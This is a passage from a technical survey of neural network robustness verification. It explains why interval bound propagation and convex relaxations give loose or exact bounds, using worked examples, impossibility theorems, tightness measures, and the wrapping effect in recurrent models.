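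For the upper bound, each chord is (11/12)(v + 0.2), and the two chords sum to (11/12)(2·x1 + 0.4). At x1 = 1.6 this is 3.3, which is 0.1 too high, because a chord equals its ReLU only at the two ends of the interval and no input with x1 = 1.6 puts both neurons at an end. At (1.6, 0.6), for example, the first neuron's input is 2.2, where its chord is exact, but the second neuron's input is 1, where its chord gives 1.1.

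### Different networks for the same function

The error of 0.1 belongs to this particular network, and a different network for the same function might have tighter bounds. For example, consider a ramp that is 1 for x up to 0, falls to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Both of these networks compute it:

1 - ReLU(x) + ReLU(x - 1) and ReLU(1 - ReLU(x)).

On [0, 2], IBP bounds the first network's output by 1 - [0, 2] + [0, 1] = [-1, 2]. For the second network, it gives the true range, [0, 1], because x appears only once. Baader, Mirman and Vechev show two other networks for the same ramp, with IBP bounds of [0, 1.5] and [0, 1] on [0, 1].

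Baader and colleagues (2023) study which continuous piecewise linear functions can be computed by a network with exact bounds on every box. These are the functions that ReLU networks compute. In the table, "yes" means that every function of that kind has such a network, "no" means that at least one doesn't, and "open" marks cases the paper did not settle.

| Relaxation | One input, never changes direction | One input, convex | One input, any shape | max(x1, x2) |
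|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no | no |
| Linear relaxation, λ always 0 or always 1 | yes | yes | open | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open | no |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first column follows from the ramp, because any increasing piecewise linear function is a constant plus a sum of rising ramps. IBP is exact for each ramp when the ramp is written with nested ReLUs. On any interval, all the ramps are lowest at the left end and highest at the right end, so adding their bounds gives the function's exact range.

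### IBP cannot be exact for |x|

The obvious network for |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x). The inputs -1 and 1 both give an output of 1, with hidden values (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), also sums to 1, but no input produces it. On the interval [-0.5, 0.5], IBP bounds each hidden value by [0, 0.5], and the resulting box contains (0.5, 0.5). IBP therefore returns [0, 1], although the true range is [0, 0.5].

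Mirman and colleagues prove that every ReLU network for |x| has this problem. If a network with one input gives the same output v at two different inputs, then the IBP bounds for some interval strictly between those inputs include v. The proof shows that each operation in a network preserves this property. A network for |x| outputs 1 at both -1 and 1, so some interval strictly between them gets an upper bound of at least 1, even though |x| is below 1 everywhere on it.

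The theorem relies on activations that never decrease. If the absolute value were an activation, one neuron could compute |x| and a suitable interval rule would be exact. Mirman and colleagues note that their theorems don't carry over to such activations, but in preliminary experiments these activations made networks no easier to train or verify.

The same theorem limits certificates for a simple classification task. Suppose the points -2 and 2 are "negative" and 0 is "positive". The classifier 1 - |x| gets all three right and is robust around each of them at every radius below 1. Any classifier with that property must output exactly 0 at -1 and at 1, because its sign changes there. By the theorem, the IBP bounds include 0 for some interval strictly between -1 and 1. So for every such network, the IBP certificate for the point 0 fails at some radius below 1. With the obvious network for 1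 - |x|, the lower bound at radius r is 1 - 2r, so the certificate fails from r = 0.5.

### Linear relaxation with one input

Linear relaxation can give the exact range of |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) on [-1, 1]. The upper bounds on the two ReLUs are their chords, (x + 1)/2 and (1 - x)/2, which add up to 1. The lower bounds, with slope λ = 0, add up to 0, so the bounds on |x| are [0, 1].

The table's result holds for a slope fixed in advance, and CROWN's usual rule can do worse. On [-1, 2], CROWN uses slope 1 for ReLU(x) and slope 0 for ReLU(-x), so its lower bound on |x| is the smallest value of x, which is -1. Minimising the area of each neuron's relaxation separately doesn't always give the best bound on the sum of the neurons' outputs.

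The triangle relaxation is less sensitive to how the network is built than the relaxation with λ = 0. For example, |x| also equals -x + 2·ReLU(x). With λ = 0, the lower bound for this network on [-1, 1] is -1. The triangle relaxation keeps both of the ReLU's lower lines, so it bounds the network below by -x + 2·max(0, x) = |x|, which has a minimum of 0. A one-layer network can build a convex function with one ReLU for each bend, and each ReLU can open to the left or to the right. Baader and colleagues show that the triangle relaxation is exact for every combination of directions, so each additional bend doubles the number of networks with exact bounds. With λ = 0, only one network of this type has exact bounds.

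This is possible with one input because each of these ReLUs receives its smallest and largest values at the two ends of the same interval, so all the chords are exact at both ends. With two inputs, different neurons can reach their extremes at different corners of the input region, as they do in the running example.

### Why no single-neuron relaxation is exact for max(x1, x2)

One ReLU can compute the larger of two numbers, since max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 - x2). This function never decreases in either input, so evaluating it at the lowest and highest corners of a box gives its true range, which is [0, 1] on the unit square. But the triangle relaxation bounds ReLU(x1 - x2) above by the chord (x1 - x2 + 1)/2. Adding x2 gives an upper bound of (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at the corner (1, 1), where the true value is 1.

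Shrinking the square doesn't make the bounds exact if two of its corners still lie on the diagonal x1 = x2. For a square of side s, the true range has width s, and the triangle relaxation gives a width of 1.5s.

Baader and colleagues prove that no other finite ReLU network avoids the error. Any such network that computes max(x1, x2) has finitely many ReLUs, so its input space splits into finitely many regions on which it is affine. Some point on the diagonal therefore has a small square around it in which every ReLU is either stable or switches exactly at the diagonal. The square must be small enough for the computed intervals to confirm this, which is possible because the bounds converge to the network's actual values as a box shrinks to a point.

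Now let z = x1 - x2. Within the square, the first layer's unstable ReLUs all receive multiples of z, and any weighted sum of them equals γz + α·ReLU(z) for some numbers γ and α. Applying a ReLU to such a sum gives the same form. The proof can therefore reduce the network layer by layer to a linear term plus a single ReLU(z), without changing the function or loosening the triangle bounds.

The simplified network must still compute max(x1, x2) on the square, so it must be x2 + ReLU(x1 - x2). Its triangle bounds are inexact, and the original network's bounds are at least as loose. The result also applies to IBP and CROWN, because no convex relaxation that treats each ReLU separately is tighter than the triangle relaxation.

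### Bounding several neurons together

A multi-neuron relaxation puts joint constraints on several neurons in a layer. For the maximum on the unit square, one such constraint is ReLU(x1 - x2) ≤ 1 - x2, which holds because neither input exceeds 1. Adding x2 to both sides turns the left side into max(x1, x2) and gives the exact upper bound of 1. The triangle relaxation can't include this constraint because it involves x2 as well as the neuron's own input, x1 - x2.

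The bound depends on how a method groups the neurons. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) points out that k-ReLU, an early multi-neuron method, considers only unstable neurons together. This network has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation and returns 1.5.

The strongest layerwise relaxation uses the smallest convex region, called the convex hull, that contains every possible combination of a layer's inputs and outputs. It is exact for any network with one hidden layer. The output of such a network is a linear function of the hidden values, and a linear function has the same minimum and maximum over a set as over the set's convex hull. In the running example at ε = 0.6, the joint constraint is

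ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2) ≤ 1 + (11/6)(x1 - 0.4).

This is exactly 0.1 below the sum of the two chords everywhere, so the upper bound falls from 3.3 to the true value of 3.2.

### Why two hidden layers can defeat it

With a second hidden layer, the next function is no longer linear and the argument fails. Mao, Zhang and Vechev give an example on the box where x1 and x2 both lie between -1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes

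u1 = ReLU(-x1 - 1.5·x2 - 0.5) and u2 = ReLU(-x1 + 1.5·x2 - 0.5),

and the rest of the network computes |u1 - 1| + |u2 - 1|, using two ReLUs for each absolute value.

When u1 and u2 are both positive, their sum is -2·x1 - 1, which is at most 1. The possible pairs (u1, u2) therefore fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments that continue along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The output is at least 1 for all of these pairs and equals 1 at (1, 0), so the true minimum is 1.

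The convex hull of the possible pairs also contains (1, 1), the point halfway between the tips of the two spikes. The output there would be |1 - 1| + |1 - 1| = 0. Any layerwise convex relaxation includes this point, so its lower bound is at most 0.

Constraints on later layers can't remove the impossible point. Each constraint in a layerwise relaxation involves only neighbouring layers, so those on the second hidden layer must allow every pair (u1, u2) that the first layer's relaxation allows. The error can also be arbitrarily large. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises the true minimum from 1 to 1,000, while the bound remains at most 0. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that the ratio between the computed width and the true width also has no upper limit.

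Constraining several consecutive layers jointly makes the relaxation exact if the constraints cover the whole network, because the relaxation then computes the convex hull of all input-output pairs. Covering any fixed fraction of the layers below 100% isn't enough. The proof adds layers that pass u1 and u2 on unchanged, until there are too many for any group of jointly constrained layers to span.

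For example, suppose a relaxation treats 90% of the layers jointly. The network above has five layers, counting affine and ReLU layers separately. Adding 55 identity layers after the first ReLU makes 60, so the relaxation can treat 54 at a time. That is too few to connect the layers before the added ones with those after, so the relaxation still allows the impossible point (1, 1). Mao, Zhang and Vechev call this limitation the universal convex barrier. They extend it to sigmoid and tanh networks and have formalized their proofs in Lean.

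### Rewriting the network

Exactness is still achievable if the verifier may change the network or split the problem. Mao, Zhang and Vechev's rewriting method adds a clipping step at the end. If the network's true range over the region is [m, n], the step replaces its output y by

m + ReLU(y - m) - ReLU(y - n).

This leaves every y between m and n unchanged, so the new network computes the same function on the region. The inputs to the two ReLUs always differ by n - m, so their outputs differ by at least 0 and at most n - m. A joint relaxation of the two neurons includes this constraint, so it keeps the final output in [m, n], however loose the bounds on y are.

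Clipping proves that, for any continuous piecewise linear function and any single region, some network computes the function and has exact bounds on that region. It is circular as a verification method, because writing down the clip requires the exact bounds. The clip also doesn't guarantee exact bounds on smaller boxes inside the region, where the function may have a different minimum and maximum.

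Even IBP can be exact on one fixed region. The nested form n - ReLU(n - m - ReLU(y - m)) clips y in the same way, and its IBP bounds stay within [m, n]. For example, 1 - ReLU(1 - ReLU(y)) with y = x2 + ReLU(x1 - x2) computes the maximum on the unit square and has IBP bounds of [0, 1]. The impossibility result for max(x1, x2) concerns exactness on every box, which is a stronger requirement. Multi-neuron relaxations meet that requirement for the maximum of two inputs because the network that computes it has a single hidden layer.

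### Splitting the input region

Splitting divides the input region into pieces without changing the network. If a piece is a convex polytope (a convex region with flat sides) and its image after every layer is one too, the strongest layerwise relaxation adds no points that the network can't produce from that piece, so it is exact there. If this holds for every piece, the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound across the pieces give the true range.

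Three pieces are enough to give exact bounds for the network with the two spikes. The first split is by the sign of the value entering u1. Where it is negative, u1 is 0 and u2 ranges over [0, 2], so the possible pairs (u1, u2) form a line segment, which is convex. Where it is positive, the pairs form the triangle and one spike, and a second split, by the sign of the value entering u2, separates these into the triangle and another segment. The output ranges over [1, 2] on each of the three pieces, so [1, 2] is the exact range for the whole box.

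On the first piece, the neuron u2 is still unstable, but the joint relaxation needs no further split. A single-neuron relaxation can generally guarantee exactness only when every neuron is stable. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that, under these stopping rules, the worst-case number of pieces is never larger for the multi-neuron relaxation than for the single-neuron one. For the maximum of d inputs, computed by comparing them one after another, a single-neuron method needs 2^(d-1) pieces, more than a million for d = 21, while the multi-neuron method needs one. However, each piece can take much more computation with the multi-neuron method, because the strongest layerwise relaxation is hard to compute for large networks.

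### Arbitrarily close bounds

These limits seem to contradict a theorem by Baader, Mirman and Vechev. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set, and any tolerance δ > 0, they construct a ReLU network whose IBP bounds are within δ of f's true minimum and maximum on every box in the set. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to sigmoid, tanh and most other activations in use.

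The construction cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. For each slice, a small network returns a value near 0 where f is below the slice and near 1 where f is above it, and a clip keeps the IBP bounds between 0 and 1. The sum of these values, each multiplied by δ/2, approximates f. If f lies well above or well below a slice on the whole box, the slice's IBP bounds are exact. Only slices near the minimum or maximum of f on the box can cause an error. There are at most two such slices at each end, and each contributes an error of at most δ/2.

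The small networks use bumps, functions that equal 1 on a rectangle and fall to 0 just outside it. A fine grid of small bumps could approximate f at single points, but its IBP bounds would be too loose. On a box that straddles two cells, each cell's bump ranges from 0 to 1, and the IBP bounds don't reflect that one of them is always high. The construction therefore includes a bump for every rectangle on the grid where f is high enough, so that a single bump covers the whole box and has IBP bounds of [1, 1].

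Baader, Mirman and Vechev illustrate the construction with f(x) = 3x - x³ on [-2, 2], using five slices and δ = 1.6. On [-1, 1], f ranges from -2 to 2 and the network's IBP bounds are [-2, 1.2]. The upper bound is below f's maximum but is still sound, because the bounds contain every output of the constructed network, which only approximates f.

The impossibility results for |x| and max(x1, x2) are compatible with the approximation theorem because they rule out only networks that compute the function exactly and have exact bounds on every box. The theorem allows an error of δ in both the function and the bounds, and a smaller δ may need a different network. In the task with the points -2, 0 and 2, applying the theorem to 1 - |x| gives a network that IBP can certify at all three points for every radius below 1 - δ. Any radius below 1 is therefore achievable with some network, but no single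 network achieves all of them. The multi-neuron barrier is also compatible with the theorem, because it concerns the bounds on a given network, while the theorem lets us choose the network for a given function.

Bounds close to the true range can require more than one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and require the network to output exactly 1 or -1 at each. They prove that no network with one hidden layer can have IBP certificates of radius α for 2/α + 5 or more of these points (rounding 2/α up). At α = 0.5, nine points are too many. The network needs more neurons the more often its output changes direction, and each neuron stays active for all points further along in one direction. The neurons' slopes largely cancel in the network but add up in IBP, so the bounds become too loose at one end of the row of points.

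### Why such networks are hard to construct

The approximating networks can be enormous. A grid with ten cells along each side has 55 possible intervals per input, so two inputs give up to 55² = 3,025 rectangles. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the maximum number of boxes is 55^784, which has more than 1,300 digits.

Wang and colleagues show that a better construction can't solve this in general. If an efficient procedure could convert any network into one whose IBP bounds are within δ of the original's true range, running IBP once on the new network would give that range to within δ. For networks with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, approximating the range to within δ is trivial if δ is at least 0.5, because [0.5, 0.5] is always close enough. For every smaller δ, they prove that it is both NP-hard and coNP-hard.

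Like Wurm's proof, this proof turns a logical formula into a network. The network's maximum is above 0.5 + δ if the formula has a solution and at most 0.5 - δ if it has none, so even a rough estimate of the maximum would show whether the formula has a solution. No efficient conversion exists unless P = NP. Replacing IBP with another efficient bounding method wouldn't help, because even approximating the range is hard. The result covers arbitrary networks in the worst case, so training could still find a network with tight bounds for a particular task.

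## How looseness is measured and how it grows

Exact bounds on a whole region are available only for some networks and regions, so most certificates rely on loose bounds. Upper and lower bounds that meet at ε = 0 can still separate far too quickly as ε grows. The rate depends on the weights, the depth and, in recurrent models, the number of steps.

### Measures of looseness

On the example network at ε = 0.1, IBP returns [1.6, 2.4], and the true range is [1.8, 2.2]. The easiest measure of looseness is the absolute width of the computed interval, 0.8. It is available for any network, but it includes real variation in the output as well as the method's error, since even exact bounds would be 0.4 apart here. *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* subtracts the true width and calls the difference, here 0.4, the excess width. A certificate depends only on the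 lower bound on the margin, so the gap between the computed and true minimums, here 0.2, is often more informative.

Calculating excess width or the gap to the true bound requires the true range, which usually means running an exact solver. An attack can be used instead, because the output on any input in the box is at least the true minimum. The true minimum therefore lies between the verifier's bound and the lowest output the attack finds. If an attack on the example stops at (0.95, 0.05), where the output is 1.9, the gap to IBP's bound is 0.3, which overstates IBP's error by 0.1. We can't tell from the gap alone how much of it comes from a loose bound and how much from a weak attack, and it can be very wide. Xie and Alanwar tested normally trained text classifiers on reviews in which an attacker may replace words with synonyms. IBP certified none of the reviews, and the attacks left accuracy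 at up to about 50%, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere between zero and the accuracy under attack.

Mao and colleagues instead define tightness as the true width divided by the computed width, which is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 in the example.

| Measure | Example at ε = 0.1 | Same network, output weights × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute width | 0.8 | 8 |
| Excess width | 0.4 | 4 |
| Gap to the true lower bound | 0.2 | 2 |
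| Gap to an attack that finds 1.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Tightness | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column multiplies both output weights by 10. If the threshold also rises from 1.4 to 14, every decision and certificate stays the same, because the margin also grows tenfold. Of the measures of looseness, only the tightness ratio is unchanged. A narrow interval may therefore reflect only small weights, an objection Mao and colleagues raise to an earlier definition of tightness based on the size of the IBP box. The ratio, however, ignores the margin, so it doesn't determine whether a prediction can be certified. IBP certifies the example at a tightness of 0.5, but even exact bounds can't certify a prediction that changes within the box.

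### Looseness near ε = 0

Exactness at zero fixes where the bounds start, but not how fast they move apart. Xie and Alanwar measure the speed by comparing two losses of margin. Let b(ε) be IBP's lower bound on the margin, so that W(ε) = b(0) - b(ε) is the margin IBP loses. Let D be the sum of the absolute values of the margin's partial derivatives at the unperturbed input. When ε is small, the worst input in the box moves every coordinate by ε against its derivative, so the true margin falls by about Dε. The looseness is

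R(ε) = W(ε)/(Dε).

As ε goes to zero, R(ε) tends to a constant G/D. When a box of very small radius ε passes through the network, each operation multiplies the radius of each of its inputs by the absolute value of the operation's derivative with respect to that input, and adds the results. The radius at the margin is therefore εG, where G is the sum, over all paths from the inputs to the margin, of the product of the absolute derivatives along the path. D uses the same paths, but adds the signed products for each input, takes the absolute value of each total, and then sums over the inputs. G/D is therefore at least 1 and, by the earlier sign condition, equals 1 only if no input has paths of opposite sign.

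In the example at (1, 0), only the paths from x2 have opposite signs, so

G = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 and D = |1 + 1| + |1 - 1| = 2.

The true lower bound on the margin is 0.6 - 2ε and IBP's is 0.6 - 4ε. IBP is therefore exact at ε = 0, but at every small positive ε its bound lies twice as far below 0.6 as the true bound does, so making ε smaller doesn't improve the ratio R. R stays at 2 until ε = 0.5, where IBP's lower bound on y reaches 0 and can't fall any further. At ε = 0.6, R has dropped to 1.67.

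The limit requires D to be positive and every operation to have a derivative at the unperturbed input. The second condition fails when a ReLU's input is exactly 0 or when classes tie for strongest rival. In the example, both ReLUs have input 0 when the network's input is (0, 0). IBP then returns [0, 4ε], which is again twice as wide as the true range, [0, 2ε]. But automatic differentiation usually sets the derivative of ReLU at 0 to 0, which makes D zero and leaves R undefined.

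Since G/D can't be below 1, a measured R clearly below 1 at a tiny ε suggests that either the bounds are unsound or the derivative is misleading. Xie and Alanwar used this as a check and found such a value for a convolutional model, possibly because repeated text produces exact ties in a layer that takes a maximum.

### Local tightness for ReLU networks

The same idea gives a measure for ReLU networks that takes little compute. Near a typical input no ReLU changes state, so the network is affine there and its true range is easy to find. Mao and colleagues define local tightness at an input as the rate at which the true width grows with ε divided by the rate at which the IBP width grows, both at ε = 0.

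Let W1, ..., WL be the weight matrices. For each hidden layer k, let Sk be the diagonal matrix that has a 1 for every neuron with a positive input and a 0 for the rest. For each output, local tightness is the row sum of

|WL · S(L-1) · W(L-1) ⋯ S1 · W1|

divided by the row sum of

|WL| · S(L-1) · |W(L-1)| ⋯ S1 · |W1|.

For the example at (1, 0), the first matrix is (2, 0) and the second is (2, 2), so the local tightness is 2/4 = 0.5, the reciprocal of G/D. Local tightness varies with the input. At (0.2, 1), the second neuron receives -0.8 and is off, so the network computes x1 + x2 nearby and the local tightness is 1.

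Mao and colleagues checked how well this value at a point predicts tightness on a box. They took a small convolutional network for MNIST digits, trained at ε = 0.05 either with IBP or on attacked images, and computed the true tightness with a mixed-integer program. The mean relative error was at most 0.5% for ε up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at ε = 0.1. The error is small because few neurons are unstable at these values of ε, and it should grow when more are unstable. In the running example at ε = 0.6, where both neurons are unstable, the true tightness is 2.4/4.4 ≈ 0.55, so the local value of 0.5 is about 8% too low.

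### Linear and quadratic excess

If G is larger than D, IBP's excess shrinks in proportion to ε, no faster than the true range. The excess of other methods shrinks like ε², so their relative error approaches zero as the box shrinks. Interval analysis describes this difference by convergence order. *Modal Intervals Revisited Part 2* (Goldsztejn, 2008) defines a method as having order α if, inside any fixed reference box, the computed bounds differ from the best possible ones by at most γw^α, where w is the width of the input box and the constant γ is the same for every input box inside the reference box.

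According to *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023), natural interval extensions such as IBP have order 1 in general, and extensions built from the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives) have order 2. The mean-value form is the standard example of the second kind. For a box X with centre c, it returns

f(c) + F'(X)·(X - c),

where F'(X) is an interval that contains every value of the derivative on X.

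The true range of f(x) = x² - x on the interval from 1 - ε to 1 + ε has width 2ε, for ε up to 0.5. Natural interval arithmetic bounds x² and x separately and gives a width of 6ε. The mean-value form bounds the derivative 2x - 1 by [1 - 2ε, 1 + 2ε] and gives ±ε(1 + 2ε), which has width 2ε + 4ε².

| ε | True width | Natural extension | Mean-value form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.0204 |

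The natural extension is three times as wide as the true range in both rows, while the mean-value form goes from 20% too wide to 2% too wide. On large boxes, the natural extension can be the tighter of the two. On [-1, 3], for example, it gives [-3, 10], while the mean-value form gives [-10, 10].

According to *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020), quadratic convergence requires the interval extension of the derivative to be Lipschitz continuous, so that a small change in the box changes the derivative's interval only slightly. Smooth activations such as sigmoid and tanh allow this, but ReLU doesn't because its derivative jumps from 0 to 1. On [-ε, ε], the derivative's interval is [0, 1] however small ε is, so the mean-value form returns [-ε, ε] when the true range is [0, ε]. The excess is again linear in the width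 of the box.

Linear relaxation of smooth activations also has a quadratic excess. On an interval of width w, a chord differs from the function by at most w²/8 times the largest absolute second derivative. For the sigmoid, whose second derivative stays below 0.097 in absolute value, the difference is less than 0.0005 at w = 0.2 and less than 0.000005 at w = 0.02. Products behave similarly, since the error of their linear bounds is at most on the order of the product of the two input widths. In a network of fixed depth, every neuron's interval has a width proportional to ε, so the total error is proportional to ε², and substitution preserves the signs in the linear part. The ε² error requires both bounding lines to stay within a constant multiple of w² of the function. The constants σ(l) and σ(u) are also sound bounds, but they differ from the sigmoid by an amount proportional to w, so using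 them makes the excess linear again.

The excess of linear relaxation on a ReLU network depends on whether the box straddles a bend. Around (1, 0) in the example, there is no excess up to ε = 0.5, because both neurons are stable. Around (0, 0), both neurons receive values in [-2ε, 2ε]. The chords add up to x1 + 2ε, so the upper bound is 3ε, and CROWN's lower lines add up to 2·x1, so the lower bound is -2ε. The interval [-2ε, 3ε] is 5ε wide, wider than IBP's [0, 4ε], and the proportions are the same at every ε. Since a convergence order must hold for all boxes in a region, including those that straddle a bend, linear relaxation of a ReLU network has only order 1 in general.

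*Relaxation via Separable Estimators* (2026) shows the same loss in an experiment. Its superposition relaxations, which bound a function by sums of one-variable functions, converged quadratically on a smooth test function. They no longer did so on a ReLU network with four hidden layers of 40 neurons that was trained to approximate that function.

The convergence order also determines how much a verifier gains from splitting the input region. *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2020) proves that the error of a linear-programming relaxation goes to zero as the pieces get smaller, and that a well-chosen finite partition removes it for ReLU networks. Making the pieces a tenth as wide reduces a linear excess to a tenth and a quadratic excess to a hundredth. In the example, only x2 has cancelling paths, so splitting along x2 is enough. Ten pieces reduce IBP's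 interval at ε = 0.1 from [1.6, 2.4] to [1.78, 2.22]. For an image, splitting every pixel's range in two would already produce too many pieces to check.

### Random weights

In an untrained network the signs of the paths are random, so nearly everything that could cancel does, and IBP misses all of it. Mao and colleagues calculate the effect for a network of two linear layers with d hidden neurons and independent Gaussian weights centred on zero. Each input reaches each output along d paths. The sum of d terms with random signs has a typical size proportional to √d, while the sum of their absolute values is proportional to d. The ratio of the average true width to the average IBP width is

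τ(d) = √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large d this is close to √(π/(2d)). It equals 1 for a single hidden neuron, about 0.79 for two, and about 0.056 for 500, at which point IBP's interval is roughly 18 times too wide.

Depth reduces tightness more than width does. For a network with L layers whose narrowest hidden layer has d neurons, tightness is at most τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋. A six-layer network with 500 neurons in each hidden layer therefore has a tightness of at most 0.00018 at initialization. The variance of the weights doesn't appear in either formula, so choosing smaller initial weights can keep the boxes from growing with depth but can't make them tighter.

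ReLUs increase tightness by a factor of about √2. About half of them are off at any given input, which removes half of the paths, so tightness behaves as if the layer had d/2 neurons. Simulations with two-layer networks on MNIST gave factors of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, compared with a theoretical value of 1.414. In a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, tightness at initialization also fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

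These figures describe the start of training, but IBP training can raise tightness almost to 1. Tang (2022) analyses a family of linear relaxations in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* and concludes that their tightness can also depend heavily on the configuration of the trained network.

### The wrapping effect

A recurrent model applies the same layer at every step, so a long sequence acts like a very deep network. IBP's error can then compound even when the true dynamics shrink every perturbation. Interval analysts call this the wrapping effect. It makes the IBP box grow without limit in a linear system by Xie and Alanwar whose state is two numbers. At each step, the system multiplies the state by the matrix U with rows (0.6, 0.6) and (-0.6, 0.6), which rotates it by 45 degrees and scales its length by about 0.85. The system then adds half the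 input to each number.

A square with sides parallel to the axes that reaches r in each direction has corners r√2 from the centre. One step turns it onto a corner and shrinks it by a factor of 0.85, so its corners now lie on the axes, 0.85 × r√2 = 1.2r from the centre. The smallest upright box around it reaches 1.2r in each direction, even though the square has shrunk. IBP keeps this whole box, including the four empty corners, and turns all of it at the next step. Adding the input contributes 0.5ε, so the radius follows r_t = 1.2·r_(t-1) + 0.5ε. Starting from zero, this gives the earlier formula, r_t = 2.5ε(1.2^t - 1).

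The true range of each coordinate can be computed directly, by adding up the effects of all past inputs on the current state.

| Step t | True radius, first coordinate | IBP radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5ε | 0.5ε |
| 3 | 1.46ε | 1.82ε |
| 10 | 2.5ε | 13ε |
| 20 | 2.9ε | 93ε |

The true radius never exceeds 3.04ε, while the IBP radius grows without limit. Each IBP step returns the best axis-aligned box for the set it receives, but boxing the set again at every step loosens the bound.

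Xie and Alanwar call a type of set exact in time when this loss never occurs. Boxes are exact in time if, when the set is replaced after every step by its smallest enclosing box, the result at each step t equals the smallest box around all the states the system can reach at step t. For a fixed matrix T and inputs that vary in every coordinate, this requires |T|^k to equal |T^k| for every k. Diagonal matrices and matrices without negative entries meet this condition. U doesn't, because U² has zeros on its diagonal and |U|² has none there.

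Linear relaxation is exact at every step in this example because backward substitution keeps the signs. Its drawback is that it has to go back through the whole sequence.

### Recurrent layers with and without wrapping

| Layers | Update of the state | IBP boxes over time |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, minGRU, S4D with real factors | Multiplies each number by its own factor between 0 and 1 | Exact in time, given the boxes for each step's factors and inputs |
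| S4D with complex factors, S5, LRU | Turns pairs of numbers and shrinks them | Wrap, and can grow without limit |
| LSTM, GRU | Mixes the numbers through gates that depend on the state | Can expand while the true state contracts |

For a layer that rotates a pair of numbers by an angle θ and shrinks it by a factor s, each step multiplies the box radius by s(|cos θ| + |sin θ|). A layer with a long memory needs s close to 1, and then even a tiny angle makes the box grow. With s = 0.99 and a rotation of one degree, the factor is about 1.007, which multiplies the radius by more than 1,000 over 1,000 steps.

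The remedy is to use a set that keeps its shape when rotated, such as a disk. Xie and Alanwar prove that if s and θ don't depend on the input, the disk's radius is at most π/2 times the distance from the centre to the farthest state the system can reach. They ran boxes and disks through the same two trained models. With boxes, the looseness R was already about 5 × 10^65 on the review alone, before they added any context. With disks, it stayed between 5,200 and 6,200, even for an infinitely long context.

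LSTMs and GRUs have no such simple fix. In the trained ones, the radius of IBP's bounds grew by a factor of 1.17 to 2.3 per token on the typical review, while true perturbations shrank. The growth ends only when the activations saturate, as in the contracting LSTM described earlier. With a perturbed token 64 positions before the end, IBP certified no review at any radius that Xie and Alanwar tried. CROWN certified every review, at no less than a tenth of its radius for an adjacent token, but each bound took about three minutes to compute.

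In Mamba, minGRU and real-factor S4D, each step shrinks a box of radius r to a·r, where a is below 1, and then adds the radius of the new input's contribution. The step doesn't rotate the box, so the recurrence itself adds no looseness. Measurements on ten trained models are consistent with this, since the median looseness changed by a factor of between 0.69 and 1.06 when the preceding text grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens. But the looseness was large at every length, between about 500 and 178,000, because the boxes fed into the recurrence are already loose.

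Gates are one likely source of looseness. A minGRU updates its state to (1 - z)h + zg, which mixes the old value h with a new value g. If h and g are both 1, the result is 1 for any z. But if z is between 0.4 and 0.6, bounding the two products separately gives [0.4, 0.6] for each and [0.8, 1.2] for their sum. A rule that treats the mixture as one operation returns exactly 1, so the looseness depends partly on how the program divides the computation. Xie and Alanwar suggest that gates may explain why Mamba and minGRU were much looser than S4D, which has no gates in its recurrence. They haven't tested this.

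The flat measurements aren't guaranteed to hold either, since stacking two such layers can make the looseness grow with distance again. Suppose the first layer keeps a running total that fades by a factor a at each step, and the second does the same with the first layer's outputs but adds them with alternating signs. A change k steps before the end reaches the output along k + 1 paths, each contributing a^k in size, but the signs alternate, so the contributions sum to either zero or a^k. IBP adds their absolute values and gets (k + 1)·a^k, which is at least k + 1 times the true effect.

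## How loose bounds weaken the guarantee for a given network

In the running example at (1, 0), IBP's lower bound on the margin falls twice as fast as the true worst-case margin as ε grows, so IBP certifies only half the radius. The "positive" decision is safe for every ε below 0.3, but IBP proves this only for ε below 0.15. Linear relaxation is exact here and proves it for every ε below 0.3.

| ε | True minimum margin | IBP | Linear relaxation |
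|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2, certified | 0.4, certified |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | -0.2, unknown | 0.2, certified |
| 0.35 | -0.1 | -0.8, unknown | -0.1, unknown |

At ε = 0.2, IBP fails to certify a decision that no input in the box can change. At ε = 0.35, both methods correctly return "unknown", since the input (0.65, 0) gives y = 1.3. A sound method with loose bounds may return "unknown" where tighter bounds would give a certificate, but it never issues a false certificate.

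As long as both losses of margin grow in proportion to ε, the certified radius is the true safe radius divided by the looseness ratio R. The lowest ratio that Xie and Alanwar measured on trained Mamba, minGRU and S4D models was about 500. At that ratio, a prediction that is safe up to ε = 0.1 gets a certified radius of 0.0002.

### From single inputs to certified accuracy

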